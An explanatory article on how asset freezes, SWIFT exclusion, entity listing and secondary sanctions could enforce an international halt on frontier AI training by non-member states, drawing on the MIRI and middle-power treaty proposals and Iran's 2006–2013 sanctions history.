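# Financial and secondary sanctions against frontier AI development outside a halt agreement

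## How financial and secondary sanctions work, and what an AI project buys from abroad

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government places on trade, payments or property to pressure a state, company or person abroad. Financial sanctions are those that work through money and banks. Most sanctions are primary, meaning they apply to the sanctioning state's own people, firms, currency and goods. Secondary sanctions penalise foreigners who deal with the target, even if the deal has no link to the sanctioning state. Governments have used both kinds against nuclear programmes, invasions and terrorist groups, and some proposals would use them to enforce a halt to artificial intelligence (AI) development.

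Those proposals concern a halt agreement, a treaty under which states would stop developing AI beyond a set level. No such treaty is in force. States that joined would be members, and the rest would be non-members. The hard case is a non-member that hosts a frontier AI project, an effort to train a general-purpose model at or beyond the most capable level so far. The central step is the training run, a continuous computation that produces the model, usually over weeks to months on thousands of chips. Members would have no legal authority over a training run on a non-member's soil, but they would have authority over their own banks, currencies and exporters. Their influence over the project would therefore depend largely on how much it relies on those.

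### What the sanctions would be for

Sanctions can pursue several aims at once, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another. *U.S. Sanctions and the Global South* (Custer, 2024) lists coercing states that break international norms, denying them the resources that pay for their conduct, and deterring others from copying them. Under a halt agreement, coercion would mean getting a non-member government to join or to close the project. Denial would mean keeping chips, money or services from the project whatever the government decides. Deterrence would mean discouraging other states from starting projects and, once secondary sanctions are in place, discouraging suppliers and banks from serving them.

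Sanctions that double the price a non-member pays for servers partly succeed at denial, but they fail at coercion if the government pays the higher price and carries on. The two aims can also conflict. Coercion requires offering something in return for compliance, usually an end to the sanctions, while denial works best when suppliers expect the sanctions to stay.

President Carter froze $14 billion of Iranian assets in November 1979, after hostages were seized at the US embassy in Tehran. In *Sanctions and the Symphony of Power* (Global Research Institute, William & Mary, 2024), the political scientist Daniel McDowell judges that the release of the money in 1981 was instrumental in freeing the hostages, an early example of sanctions relief achieving its aim. The American freezes of Libyan assets in 1986 and Panamanian assets in 1988 failed to achieve their aim, which was to isolate and weaken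 the two countries' rulers and perhaps to invite their overthrow.

### Asset freezes

An asset freeze, which American law calls blocking, is an order forbidding anyone in the jurisdiction to move a named person's property or deal with that person. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) issues the order, usually by adding a name to its List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN List). McDowell counts more than 15,000 names on the list, including companies, funds and state bodies as well as individuals.

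The order binds US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone on US soil, and US companies and their foreign branches. In some programmes, including those on Iran and North Korea, OFAC also requires foreign subsidiaries of US owners to comply. Other foreigners have a narrower duty not to cause an American to break the rules, for instance by removing a blocked firm's name from a payment.

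As soon as the firm is listed, any US bank that holds its money must freeze it, and the bank must report the freeze to OFAC within ten business days. Unlike a seizure, a freeze leaves the firm with legal title to its property, but the firm can no longer withdraw, sell or transfer it. OFAC says banks may hold frozen payments in separate accounts or pool them, provided that their records would let them release a particular sum later with the right interest. The rule also covers physical goods. An American shipping company carrying a crate in which a blocked firm has an interest must keep the crate rather than return it to the sender.

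A company also counts as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 per cent or more of it, even if it is not named on any list. Two blocked investors with stakes of 30 and 25 per cent are enough. OFAC can make exceptions by issuing a specific licence, which covers one applicant, or a general licence, which is published and covers a whole class of transactions.

### Banking exclusion

Payment systems mostly work inside one country and in one currency. A foreign bank that wants to pay in dollars therefore needs an account, called a correspondent account, at a bank inside the American system. According to the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a body of central banks, correspondent banks pay by sending one another messages over SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that carries most cross-border payment instructions. Each message specifies which account the receiving bank should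 debit or credit.

A government can act against either the correspondent accounts or the payment messages. If it orders its own banks to close the target bank's correspondent accounts, the target bank loses that route into the currency as soon as those banks comply.

In practice, the Council of the EU decides which banks are excluded from SWIFT. SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law, founded in 1973 to replace the telex, and it connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. By its own account, it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and must follow EU law. The one exception came in November 2018, when SWIFT suspended certain Iranian banks on its own decision, citing the stability of the financial system. Exclusion is quick but not immediate, and in 2022 it took eleven days each time. SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March under a regulation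 of 1 March, three Belarusian banks on 20 March under a regulation of 9 March, and a further group on 14 June under regulations published on 3 June.

Losing SWIFT also hurts a bank less than news coverage tends to suggest, because the bank may still have money and correspondent accounts. The European Commission (2023), in *Specialised financial messaging services*, said that EU firms could still conduct permitted trade through disconnected Russian banks, as long as the EU had not also frozen those banks' assets and the parties confirmed their payment orders by paper, fax or email, which is slow and prone to error. In July 2025 the EU closed this route for certain Russian banks by banning its firms from any transaction with them.

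### Entity listing

The Entity List deals with goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes it, and a committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who goes on it. The first version, in February 1997, named buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

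A listing binds anyone who handles US-controlled items, in any country. From the day it takes effect, a supplier with a finished order for the listed firm must stop and apply for a licence. The most common policy on such applications is a presumption of denial, according to the November 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). The listed firm can ask the committee to remove it, but the restrictions stay in place during the committee's review.

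The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. For some listed firms, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence even for a foreign-made component if the seller knows that it will go into equipment that the listed firm makes, buys or orders. The rule matters for AI hardware because a chip can be designed in one country and manufactured in another without ever entering the United States.

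A listing, on the other hand, does not freeze the firm's money. Under the bureau's guidance, a listing does not in itself prohibit wire transfers, although a bank that knowingly finances an illegal shipment commits a separate violation. Unlike a freeze, a listing also does not extend through ownership. Under the November 2025 guidance, the requirement does not apply to a legally separate, unlisted subsidiary unless it acts as a front.

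### Secondary sanctions

The measures so far need some American or European connection, through a bank, a citizen, a currency or a component. In 1996 Congress tried to penalise foreign companies without requiring such a connection. The Iran-Libya Sanctions Act required the president to penalise any foreign company that invested in developing either country's energy sector. European governments objected strongly and no penalties followed, but McDowell treats the law as the start of secondary sanctions.

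The later and more effective version works through banks. Under the *Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2012), the US Treasury can act against a foreign bank that it finds has knowingly done certain kinds of business, such as a significant transaction for someone blocked over Iran's weapons programmes. The rules cover conduct "in any location or currency". The Treasury can forbid US banks to hold a correspondent account for the foreign bank, or allow the account under strict conditions, such as a ban on trade finance, a restriction to personal remittances, or a cap on volume. The foreign bank's name then goes on a public register, the CAPTA List.

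The order legally binds only US banks. The foreign bank can still serve its client, but it loses access to the dollar if it does. In some programmes the Treasury can also put the foreign bank on the SDN List, which freezes its assets. An executive order of late 2023 extended the threat of sanctions to foreign banks that support Russia's arms industry, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024) warned clients that this mattered even for business outside US jurisdiction.

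### One payment, step by step

A hypothetical purchase shows where each measure applies. An AI firm in a non-member state orders $400 million of servers from a manufacturer in a third country. Neither company is American, but they agree to settle in dollars.

1. The AI firm tells its bank at home to pay. The bank deducts $400 million from the firm's account.
2. The AI firm's bank sends a SWIFT message to its correspondent in New York, with instructions to debit the bank's dollar account there and pass the money on.
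3. The correspondent debits the account and pays another New York bank, at which the server maker's bank keeps its own dollar account.
4. That New York bank credits the account and sends a SWIFT message to tell the server maker's bank.
5. The server maker's bank credits its customer, and the server maker ships the goods.

The dollars have stayed in the United States, where two New York banks have changed the balances of two foreign banks. This is why the American government has a say in a sale between two other countries.

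If OFAC has frozen the AI firm's assets, the payment stops at step 3. The New York correspondent checks the message, finds the firm's name and must hold the $400 million, without forwarding or returning it. The outcome is milder if the correspondent has merely closed the account of the AI firm's bank. It then has no account to debit, so the money stays in the firm's home country and the firm can look for another route. Exclusion from SWIFT interrupts step 2, though a fax might replace the SWIFT message if the correspondent is willing to act on one. An Entity List entry affects the shipment, not the payment. If the servers contain chips under US control, their maker needs an American licence to ship them and will probably not get it.

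Suppose the two companies avoid the dollar by repricing the order in the server maker's currency. The AI firm's bank pays from an account it holds at the server maker's bank. No American bank sees the transaction, so neither the freeze nor the closed account stops it. The server maker's bank has no branch, owner or employee in the United States, and the payment is legal in its own country. But its other customers use its dollar account in New York to pay for oil and aircraft and to service their loans. Under secondary sanctions, the Treasury can have that account closed because the bank handles the AI firm's business, so many banks in this position will turn the firm away.

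### The bank's comparison

The choice before the server maker's bank can be written as a comparison. Let *π* be the profit it expects from the AI firm, *V* the value of its access to the dollar, and *p* the chance that serving the AI firm will cost it that access. A bank that cares only about expected profit refuses when

*π* < *p* × *V*

or, put differently, when *p* is greater than *π*/*V*. The figures below are invented. They show three banks that would each earn $20 million from the same client over ten years and that each put the chance of a penalty at 5 per cent.

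| Bank | Value of dollar access over ten years | Expected loss at a 5% chance | Chance above which it refuses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large trading bank | $2,000 million | $100 million | 1% | Refuses |
| Regional bank | $100 million | $5 million | 20% | Accepts |
| Bank with almost no dollar business | $10 million | $0.5 million | None | Accepts |

A large bank will give up a client over quite a small risk, so the United States can get results from a threat it seldom carries out. McDowell notes that the United States has enforced secondary sanctions selectively, against a small number of European and Chinese firms. A bank with hardly any dollar business has so little to lose that even certain punishment would not deter it. A non-member could look for such a bank or set one up, and the sanctioning state would then have to threaten the companies and banks that deal with it.

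The same arithmetic explains overcompliance, which is refusing business that sanctions allow. Suppose the large bank earns $500,000 from a client whose trade is lawful, but there is one chance in a thousand that the bank has misread the rules and will lose its dollar access. The expected loss is $2 million, so it drops the client. Checking the client also costs money, which reduces the profit the bank weighs against that risk. Willkie (2019), a law firm, reported that some financial institutions had rejected transactions that general licences plainly permitted. Finextra's *Correspondent banking relationships* describes banks cutting off customers and whole regions where the returns do not cover the cost of compliance. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* examined SWIFT messages from 2011 to 2018 and found correspondents leaving the business selectively or keeping fewer client banks.

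Real banks do not follow the formula exactly, because managers may fear a penalty out of proportion to its likelihood, and a very large bank may believe that Washington would not dare to cut it off. But the formula is still useful for seeing what each side would try to change. The sanctioning state can raise *p* by investigating more banks. A non-member can lower *p* by concealment, raise *π* by paying above the market rate, or lower *V* by moving trade into other currencies. China has been moving its trade into renminbi for some years. Its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, opened in 2015, settles payments in renminbi without using the American financial system. McDowell reports that it had over 1,500 participating banks and was clearing more than 500 billion renminbi (about $70 billion) a day by the end of 2023. The share of China's cross-border trade settled in renminbi rose from 11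 per cent in 2017 to 30 per cent at the end of 2023. The dollar was still by far the most widely used currency, with 40 to 60 per cent of the world total in each of reserves, bank liabilities, securities and cross-border payments.

All this assumes that the United States belongs to the halt agreement. If it didn't, members could still freeze assets and close accounts in their own currencies, and EU members could still cut banks off from SWIFT, but *V* would be far smaller for most banks.

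### What a frontier project buys, and where

All the sanctions described here target dealings with foreigners, so how much they can affect an AI project depends on what it needs from abroad. The table assumes a non-member country with its own engineers, power grid and currency but no factory for the most advanced chips.

| Need | Does it cross a border? | Can the state pay for it at home in its own currency? | Most direct measure |
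|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | No, except for weaker domestic designs | Entity listing with the foreign direct product rule |
| Memory (the fast kind mounted beside the processor) | Yes | No, unless a domestic maker exists | The same |
| Servers | The parts do; assembly need not | Assembly only | The same, and secondary sanctions on the maker |
| Rented computing | Yes, if the data centre is abroad | Only in domestic data centres | Asset freeze, and secondary sanctions on the data centre's owner |
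| Capital | Only if investors are foreign | Yes | Asset freeze and bans on investment |
| Staff | Only foreign recruits and people working abroad | Mostly | Asset freeze, which bars Americans from working for the firm |
| Customers | Only foreign ones | Yes, and the state can be a customer itself | Asset freeze, and secondary sanctions on buyers |

Capital, staff and customers are the easiest for a determined government to replace. It can fund the project from its own budget, pay salaries in its own currency and buy the finished model. Sanctions can target foreign investors, as in October 2026, when OFAC imposed five restrictions on funds of the Chinese start-up investor Miracle Plus: a freeze, a $10 million yearly limit on loans from US banks, and bans on foreign exchange dealings, bank transfers and significant American investment (OFAC, *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of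 2022 (PAIPA) Designations*, 2026). Such restrictions can hurt a private company badly, but they matter much less to a project that a government is prepared to fund.

Hardware is different because a government cannot make a foreign chip factory accept the currency it creates. It has to pay in foreign currency that the seller can spend, which it must earn through exports or draw from reserves, and it has to find a bank willing to pass the payment on. Even a non-member with plenty of foreign currency still needs a supplier who will ship.

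Rented computing fits these categories badly. The chips stay in a data centre in a third country, and the customer uses them over the internet. Nothing is shipped, so a rule about shipments does not obviously apply to the rental. But the customer pays rent every month, and the data centre's owner needs a bank. Financial measures may well work better here than export controls, and they could interrupt a contract that is already running.

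Sanctions have much less effect on chips that the project already owns and keeps at home. An American freeze on the owner does not stop the chips from running, and the project pays for power and wages in local currency. The freeze would affect the project later, when processors fail and it has to order replacements from abroad.

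## Proposals to sanction AI development outside a halt agreement

Two draft agreements set out what members would do about a state that kept building frontier AI. One is designed for a halt led jointly by the United States and China. The other is for a halt that neither joins at first, so smaller countries have to press both to take part. Both call for economic pressure before force, but the two groups of members would have very different banks, currencies and suppliers to work with.

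### A halt led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. It expects such a system to kill everyone if developers build it with present methods. In November 2025, its governance researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty proposes a coalition under an Executive Council. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus.

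Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations. By 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

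Non-members would lose access to AI chips and to the equipment for making them. Article XII applies to both members and non-members. It lets any member take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, where there is credible evidence that a state or company is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. Members should ordinarily first try other measures, including trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The article sets no timetable for these measures and lets members skip them in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A training run already under way could easily count as time-sensitive, so members might not have to try sanctions first when a project is closest to finishing.

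The draft sets deadlines only for disputes between members. A member that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the council can call an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions. The deadlines do not apply to non-members because they have not agreed to answer complaints.

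Scher and colleagues claim little for sanctions alone. In their notes on withdrawal, they observe that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, came under UN sanctions and continued its weapons programme. In a separate, more positive post, the same team at MIRI calls North Korea and Iran good historical examples of how to deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology, although the example from Iran is sabotage. The two statements are compatible if sanctions are meant to deter other states, since North Korea's weapons are evidence against sanctions as a means of coercion but weaker evidence about deterrence. In the post, MIRI relies mainly on hardware. A non-member without chips cannot complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time, and one that already has chips will see them wear out. MIRI also proposes giving non-members that join access to the coalition's computing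 clusters for permitted uses.

### A halt led by middle powers

The second proposal comes from Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations. It addresses middle powers, countries with some economic weight but no realistic chance of building superintelligence first. The two organisations expect these countries to end up dependent on whichever superpower wins the race to superintelligence, unless the race causes human extinction. They conclude that middle powers should work together to stop the race.

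The agreement would enter into force once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. Signatories would not have to impose penalties until then, so countries could sign early to show that they were willing without provoking a superpower alone. The population condition is harder to meet, because the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have roughly 30 per cent of world GDP but less than a tenth of world population. They would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, to join them.

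The red lines mark increasingly dangerous stages of AI research and development outside an agreed inspection system. The suggested rules for that system are like MIRI's. The proposal's main concern is AI that automates AI research, on the grounds that whoever gets there first would pull further and further ahead. Members would start with export controls on AI hardware and software, and restrictions on AI services from non-members. As a state or company crossed further lines, members would strengthen the export controls, then add targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut off all economic relations. Asset freezes and banking exclusion would presumably come in with the targeted sanctions. For the most dangerous work, members would also claim a right of self-defence.

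The agreement would set the penalty for crossing each red line in advance, and all members would impose it at the same time. A government could then see what penalty each step would bring, and if it retaliated, it would be retaliating against the whole coalition instead of one country.

The authors concede that even complete isolation may fail. Once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose sanctions cost a government *C* a year for the *T* years that its project needs, and the government thinks it has a probability *q* of winning something worth *G*. If it looks only at expected gain, it carries on when

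*q* × *G* > *C* × *T*

Suppose sanctions cost a country 5 per cent of national income a year for three years, or 15 per cent of one year's income in total. If its leaders value superintelligence at ten years' income, any chance of success above 1.5 per cent is enough for them to continue. Sanctions twice as harsh would raise that threshold only to 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the result does not depend much on them as long as the value placed on superintelligence is very large and the wait is short. Sanctions that delay the project work somewhat better, because they make *T* longer and may also reduce *q*.

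The effect of sanctions therefore depends largely on what leaders think they would gain from AI development. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that a state might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. It argues that the real odds are far worse, and that leaders who understood them would want a ban for their own sake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to make the more limited argument that a moratorium is not necessarily against a superpower's self-interest. If that is right, sanctions would matter most for undecided governments, because a government convinced of the danger would hardly need them and one convinced that it was about to win would probably put up with them.

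### Who decides, who pays and what ends a sanction

Neither proposal has a settled procedure for putting a foreign company on a sanctions list. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council judges violations by members, and since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Article XII leaves each member to decide on action against non-members, so a developer might lose access to US banks but keep an account in China. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, members have no duty to enforce the ban on non-signatories, but must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to do so. That leaves open whether a member impedes such measures by letting its banks serve the target, and the effect of financial sanctions depends largely on the answer. Conjecture and ControlAI want all members to act together, which requires a common decision that someone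 has crossed a red line, but their published outline names no body to make it.

The MIRI draft's standard of evidence is "credible evidence", which it does not define. The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so members would have to show that a training run was too large but not what the developer intended. Showing a run's size is still difficult in a country that admits no inspectors. The draft relies on satellites, intelligence services and whistleblowers, and it encourages members to cooperate in monitoring non-members but does not oblige them to. A coalition of middle powers would find this harder, since the two states with the most relevant intelligence might both be targets.

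Under the MIRI draft, the council's members would pay for the coalition's regular budget. MIRI also wants richer members to help poorer ones cover their costs and give them technical assistance. Neither arrangement compensates anyone for lost trade. The middle-power proposal would spread the target's retaliation over all members, but the sanctions themselves would still hurt some members more than others. A Korean memory maker or a Dutch equipment maker could lose one of its largest markets, while a member with no chip industry would lose very little. The companies that lose most would probably lobby for exceptions.

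The most serious gap in the MIRI draft is that it sets no conditions for ending sanctions, so a non-member that closed its project would have no promise of relief. The draft does set such conditions for force. Under Article XII, force must stop when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, when the target has verifiably given up or destroyed its chips, or when the acting state finds that the threat has passed. Whoever uses force must also publish the conditions for ending it. The same conditions could apply to sanctions, but the draft would need to specify which one a state must meet. Lifting sanctions when a state stops a training run would leave it with the chips and engineers to start again, while requiring it to surrender its chips first might lead it to accept the sanctions instead.

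### Splitting the coalition

Critics of the middle-power plan also doubt that the coalition would hold. The United States could make early defection attractive by dealing with each member separately, using tariffs against one and offering a security guarantee to another. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan an all-in strategy with no off-ramps and great rewards for defection, and thinks it impossible to sell to such a varied group of governments.

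Nagy's *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure* examines a recent parallel, the failure of Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada to resist American tariff threats together. Nagy treats their position as a prisoner's dilemma with several players, in which each country gains by making its own deal even though all would do better if they all held out. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, argued in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. Colby is not a neutral observer, since his own government would be one of the coalition's targets.

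A co-author of the plan agrees that the objection is a good one and says there was no time to address it in the first version. He suggests very heavy penalties for leaving, but thinks the outcome ultimately depends on how deeply the members believe in the danger. A government would be difficult to bribe if it expected an American superintelligence to dismantle its state even in the best case. This is a reasonable answer, and it distinguishes the case from a tariff dispute, but heavy exit penalties could also discourage countries from joining, particularly those that already expect American pressure.

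Some members would be easier to split off than others. In *The Middle Power Dilemma?*, Drezner doubts that the superpowers will force everyone to choose sides, and cites India as a country that may keep more room for manoeuvre. India would also contribute the most towards meeting the population condition. The EU is more exposed than its size suggests, because its sanctions require unanimity among member governments, so a superpower could block a new measure by winning over just one of them.

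### Who holds the financial lever

Marks points out in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways* that the United States still has unmatched advantages in finance and the dollar system. Whether these advantages help or hinder a halt depends on whether the United States supports it.

| Who is outside | Money and banks | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller state | Members control access to the dollar and the renminbi | Members control nearly all production |
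| China | Members control the dollar; China can pay in renminbi | Members control the best designs, machines and memory |
| The United States | The target controls the dollar | Members may control machines, factories and memory |
| Both | Members have the euro, the yen and influence over SWIFT | As above, but both superpowers can retaliate |

The first row is the situation MIRI has in mind. Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, as MIRI notes, so a joint threat from the two would be hard to evade. The target's banks could not easily switch from the dollar to the renminbi if China also turned them away.

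If China stays outside the agreement, the threat to close dollar accounts still works against many foreign banks, but less well inside China. The state and a very large home market could replace a Chinese developer's foreign investors and customers, and small banks with no dollar business could handle its payments. The largest Chinese banks need dollars, but they also finance a good deal of the members' trade, so cutting them off would hurt both sides. The members would still have leverage over hardware, since China is still trying to reproduce each step of the chip supply chain and MIRI describes its progress as slow.

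If the United States were outside the agreement, an American developer could still earn, borrow and pay wages in dollars without using a foreign bank. If the EU had SWIFT disconnect American banks, it would interrupt Europe's own dollar payments. Washington could also retaliate with secondary sanctions against any bank that helped enforce the halt. The large trading bank that dropped an AI client to protect $2 billion of dollar access would then have reason to keep such clients.

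Middle powers would therefore have to rely on withholding goods. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, and two of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are Korean. Leicht accepts that such countries have leverage but thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

### The legal basis

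Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A non-member that trains a model above 10²⁴ FLOP therefore does not breach the coalition's agreement.

Members could still apply much economic pressure without special justification. A state may generally refuse to sell chips, close its market to a foreign AI service or deny visas, unless it has agreed otherwise. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat American economic measures against Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, but it found that the trade embargo violated a treaty between the two countries. Trade treaties would be the main obstacle here too. Members would have to argue that a foreign training run falls within the exception for essential security interests in World Trade Organization rules.

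Freezing a government's own property is harder to defend, since international law gives state assets, especially central bank reserves, considerable protection. The usual defence would be that the freeze is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act by which a state responds to another state's breach of international law. Members might say that the target has breached its duty not to let its territory be used to cause serious harm to other states, but no international court has applied that duty to the training of an AI model. Members would also have to show that they were entitled to respond. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow an injured state to take countermeasures. They leave open whether other states may do so when the duty is owed to the whole world, and lawyers still dispute this. A member that cheats is a simpler case, because it has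 broken an obligation to the other members.

The legality of secondary sanctions is also disputed. The United States argues that it is only deciding who may use its own financial system. The EU has never accepted this, and a 1996 EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions.

The Security Council could avoid most of these problems. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it require every UN member to interrupt economic relations with a state, whether or not that state has joined a particular treaty. Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, even though North Korea had already announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The council could therefore act against a small state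 without a protector, but not against the United States or China. Even if both countries joined the halt, Russia could veto sanctions on itself or an ally.

National law is less of an obstacle, at least in the United States. A president could probably freeze a foreign developer's assets without a new law, since the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 already permits this after the declaration of a national emergency over a threat from abroad. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Abroad, the United States would pursue international agreements, coordination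 with allies and policies such as export controls. The summary does not mention financial sanctions. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

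## Iran, 2006 to 2026: banking exclusion, a nuclear deal and its collapse

Iran is the clearest case of a government accepting limits on a strategic technology in return for relief from financial sanctions. It reached an interim deal in 2013 and a full agreement in 2015, and it kept to the limits until 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to a higher level than ever, under sanctions at least as severe as those before the deal.

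Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent of the isotope U-235. Power reactors mostly need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons about 90 per cent. Iran raises the concentration with centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders linked in groups called cascades. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for weapons, much as the same chips can train a permitted or a forbidden model. The negotiators therefore argued over how many centrifuges Iran could run and how far it could enrich uranium.

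### Building the pressure, 2006 to 2012

Iran completed its first full cascade, of 164 centrifuges, in March 2006, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. The UN Security Council responded with six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). They ordered Iran to suspend sensitive nuclear work and cooperate with inspectors. Resolution 1737 froze the assets of named people and companies and banned the supply of most nuclear goods. Resolution 1747 banned Iran from exporting arms. Resolution 1929, in 2010, banned sales of major weapons to Iran and urged governments to be cautious in dealing with its banks. None restricted oil sales, which earned most of Iran's foreign currency. The resolutions' main effect was probably political, since the EU went on to adopt sanctions nearly as broad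 as the American ones.

Meanwhile, from 2006, US Treasury officials briefed foreign bankers on how Iran used the financial system, and by early 2013 they had persuaded at least 80 banks to stop handling Iranian business. In November 2008 the Treasury also ended "U-turn" payments, in which a foreign bank obtained dollars through New York for a deal involving Iran. The Dutch bank ING paid $619 million in 2012, and BNP Paribas of France about $9 billion in 2014, for breaking the rules in dealings with Iran, Sudan and Cuba. These were penalties under primary sanctions, because the payments had passed through the United States.

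A 2010 law removed the need for that connection by giving the Treasury its power over foreign banks' correspondent accounts. In July 2012 the Treasury used this power against two banks, Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq and Bank of Kunlun in China. Elaf cut back its Iranian business, and the Treasury lifted the penalty within ten months. Kunlun, an affiliate of a Chinese state oil company, kept processing Iranian payments for years. Like the third bank in the earlier table, it had little dollar business to lose, and China could route Iranian trade through it without exposing its largest banks.

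The decisive law, enacted on 31 December 2011, directed the US president to cut off foreign banks that knowingly made significant transactions with Iran's central bank (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The central bank collected the country's oil revenue, so any bank that paid for Iranian oil now risked its access to the dollar. SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned in March 2012, and an EU ban on buying Iranian oil took full effect in July. The EU also barred its insurers from covering Iranian oil cargoes, which made it harder for Asian buyers to find tankers.

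### How the oil exemption worked

Iran was exporting about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011. Removing all of that at once would have pushed up the price of oil, and cutting off the main banks of Japan, India and China would have hurt the United States as well. Congress therefore exempted banks from the penalty if their country had "significantly reduced" its purchases of Iranian oil. Those banks could keep dealing with Iran's central bank, for oil and for other goods. The administration reviewed each exemption every 180 days, and according to the Congressional Research Service, a country had to cut its purchases by about 20 per cent each time to keep its exemption. The president also had to confirm periodically that the world had enough oil from other suppliers.

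With repeated cuts of that size, a country buying 500,000 barrels a day would have to go down to 400,000 at the first review and 205,000 at the fourth, after two years. Twenty governments received exemptions in 2012, starting with Japan. Between 2011 and the period of the interim deal, Japan, India, South Korea and Turkey each reduced their purchases by 40 to 45 per cent. China kept its exemption despite reducing its purchases by only a quarter, from 550,000 to 410,000 barrels a day. American officials evidently applied the rule less strictly to China because punishing it would have done the United States the most harm.

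In February 2013 Congress also restricted how Iran could spend its export revenue. A buyer's bank had to pay Iran into an account in the buyer's country, and Iran could spend the money only on that country's goods. Iran could use revenue from India to buy Indian rice, for example, but not German machinery. By 2015 Iran had about $115 billion abroad that it could not use freely, although it owed roughly half of that to creditors such as China.

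The second rule, which ties export earnings to the country that paid them, might be more useful to a halt coalition than the first. Gradual cuts suit oil because the seller needs the income every month, but gradual cuts in chip sales would give a non-member two years' notice to stockpile. Under the second rule, a government could sell gas to one neighbour for years without getting money it could spend on servers in another.

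### The economy and the programme, side by side

The table sets the effect on Iran's economy against the growth of its nuclear programme.

| Year | Oil exports (million barrels a day) | Rials per dollar, open market | Output | Centrifuges installed | Low-enriched uranium made to date (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Over 2 | 10,000 | Up about 6% | 6,700 | 1,800 |
| 2011 | 2.5 | 15,000 | Up about 3% | 9,900 | 5,600 |
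| 2012 | 1.5 | 30,000 | Down about 7% | 13,200 | 7,600 |
| 2013 | 1.1 | 30,000 | Down slightly | 19,100 | 10,400 |

The economic figures are rounded, and statisticians have revised the output figures more than once. Most of the nuclear figures come from inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and cover the main plant at Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow. The 2010 centrifuge count dates from January and comes from the Institute for Science and International Security. The 2011 entries date from February 2012 and come from the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (2012). The 2012 entries combine World Nuclear News' *Iran continues with enrichment program* with the Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities*. The 2013 entries come from *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, Kimball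 and Thielmann, 2013).

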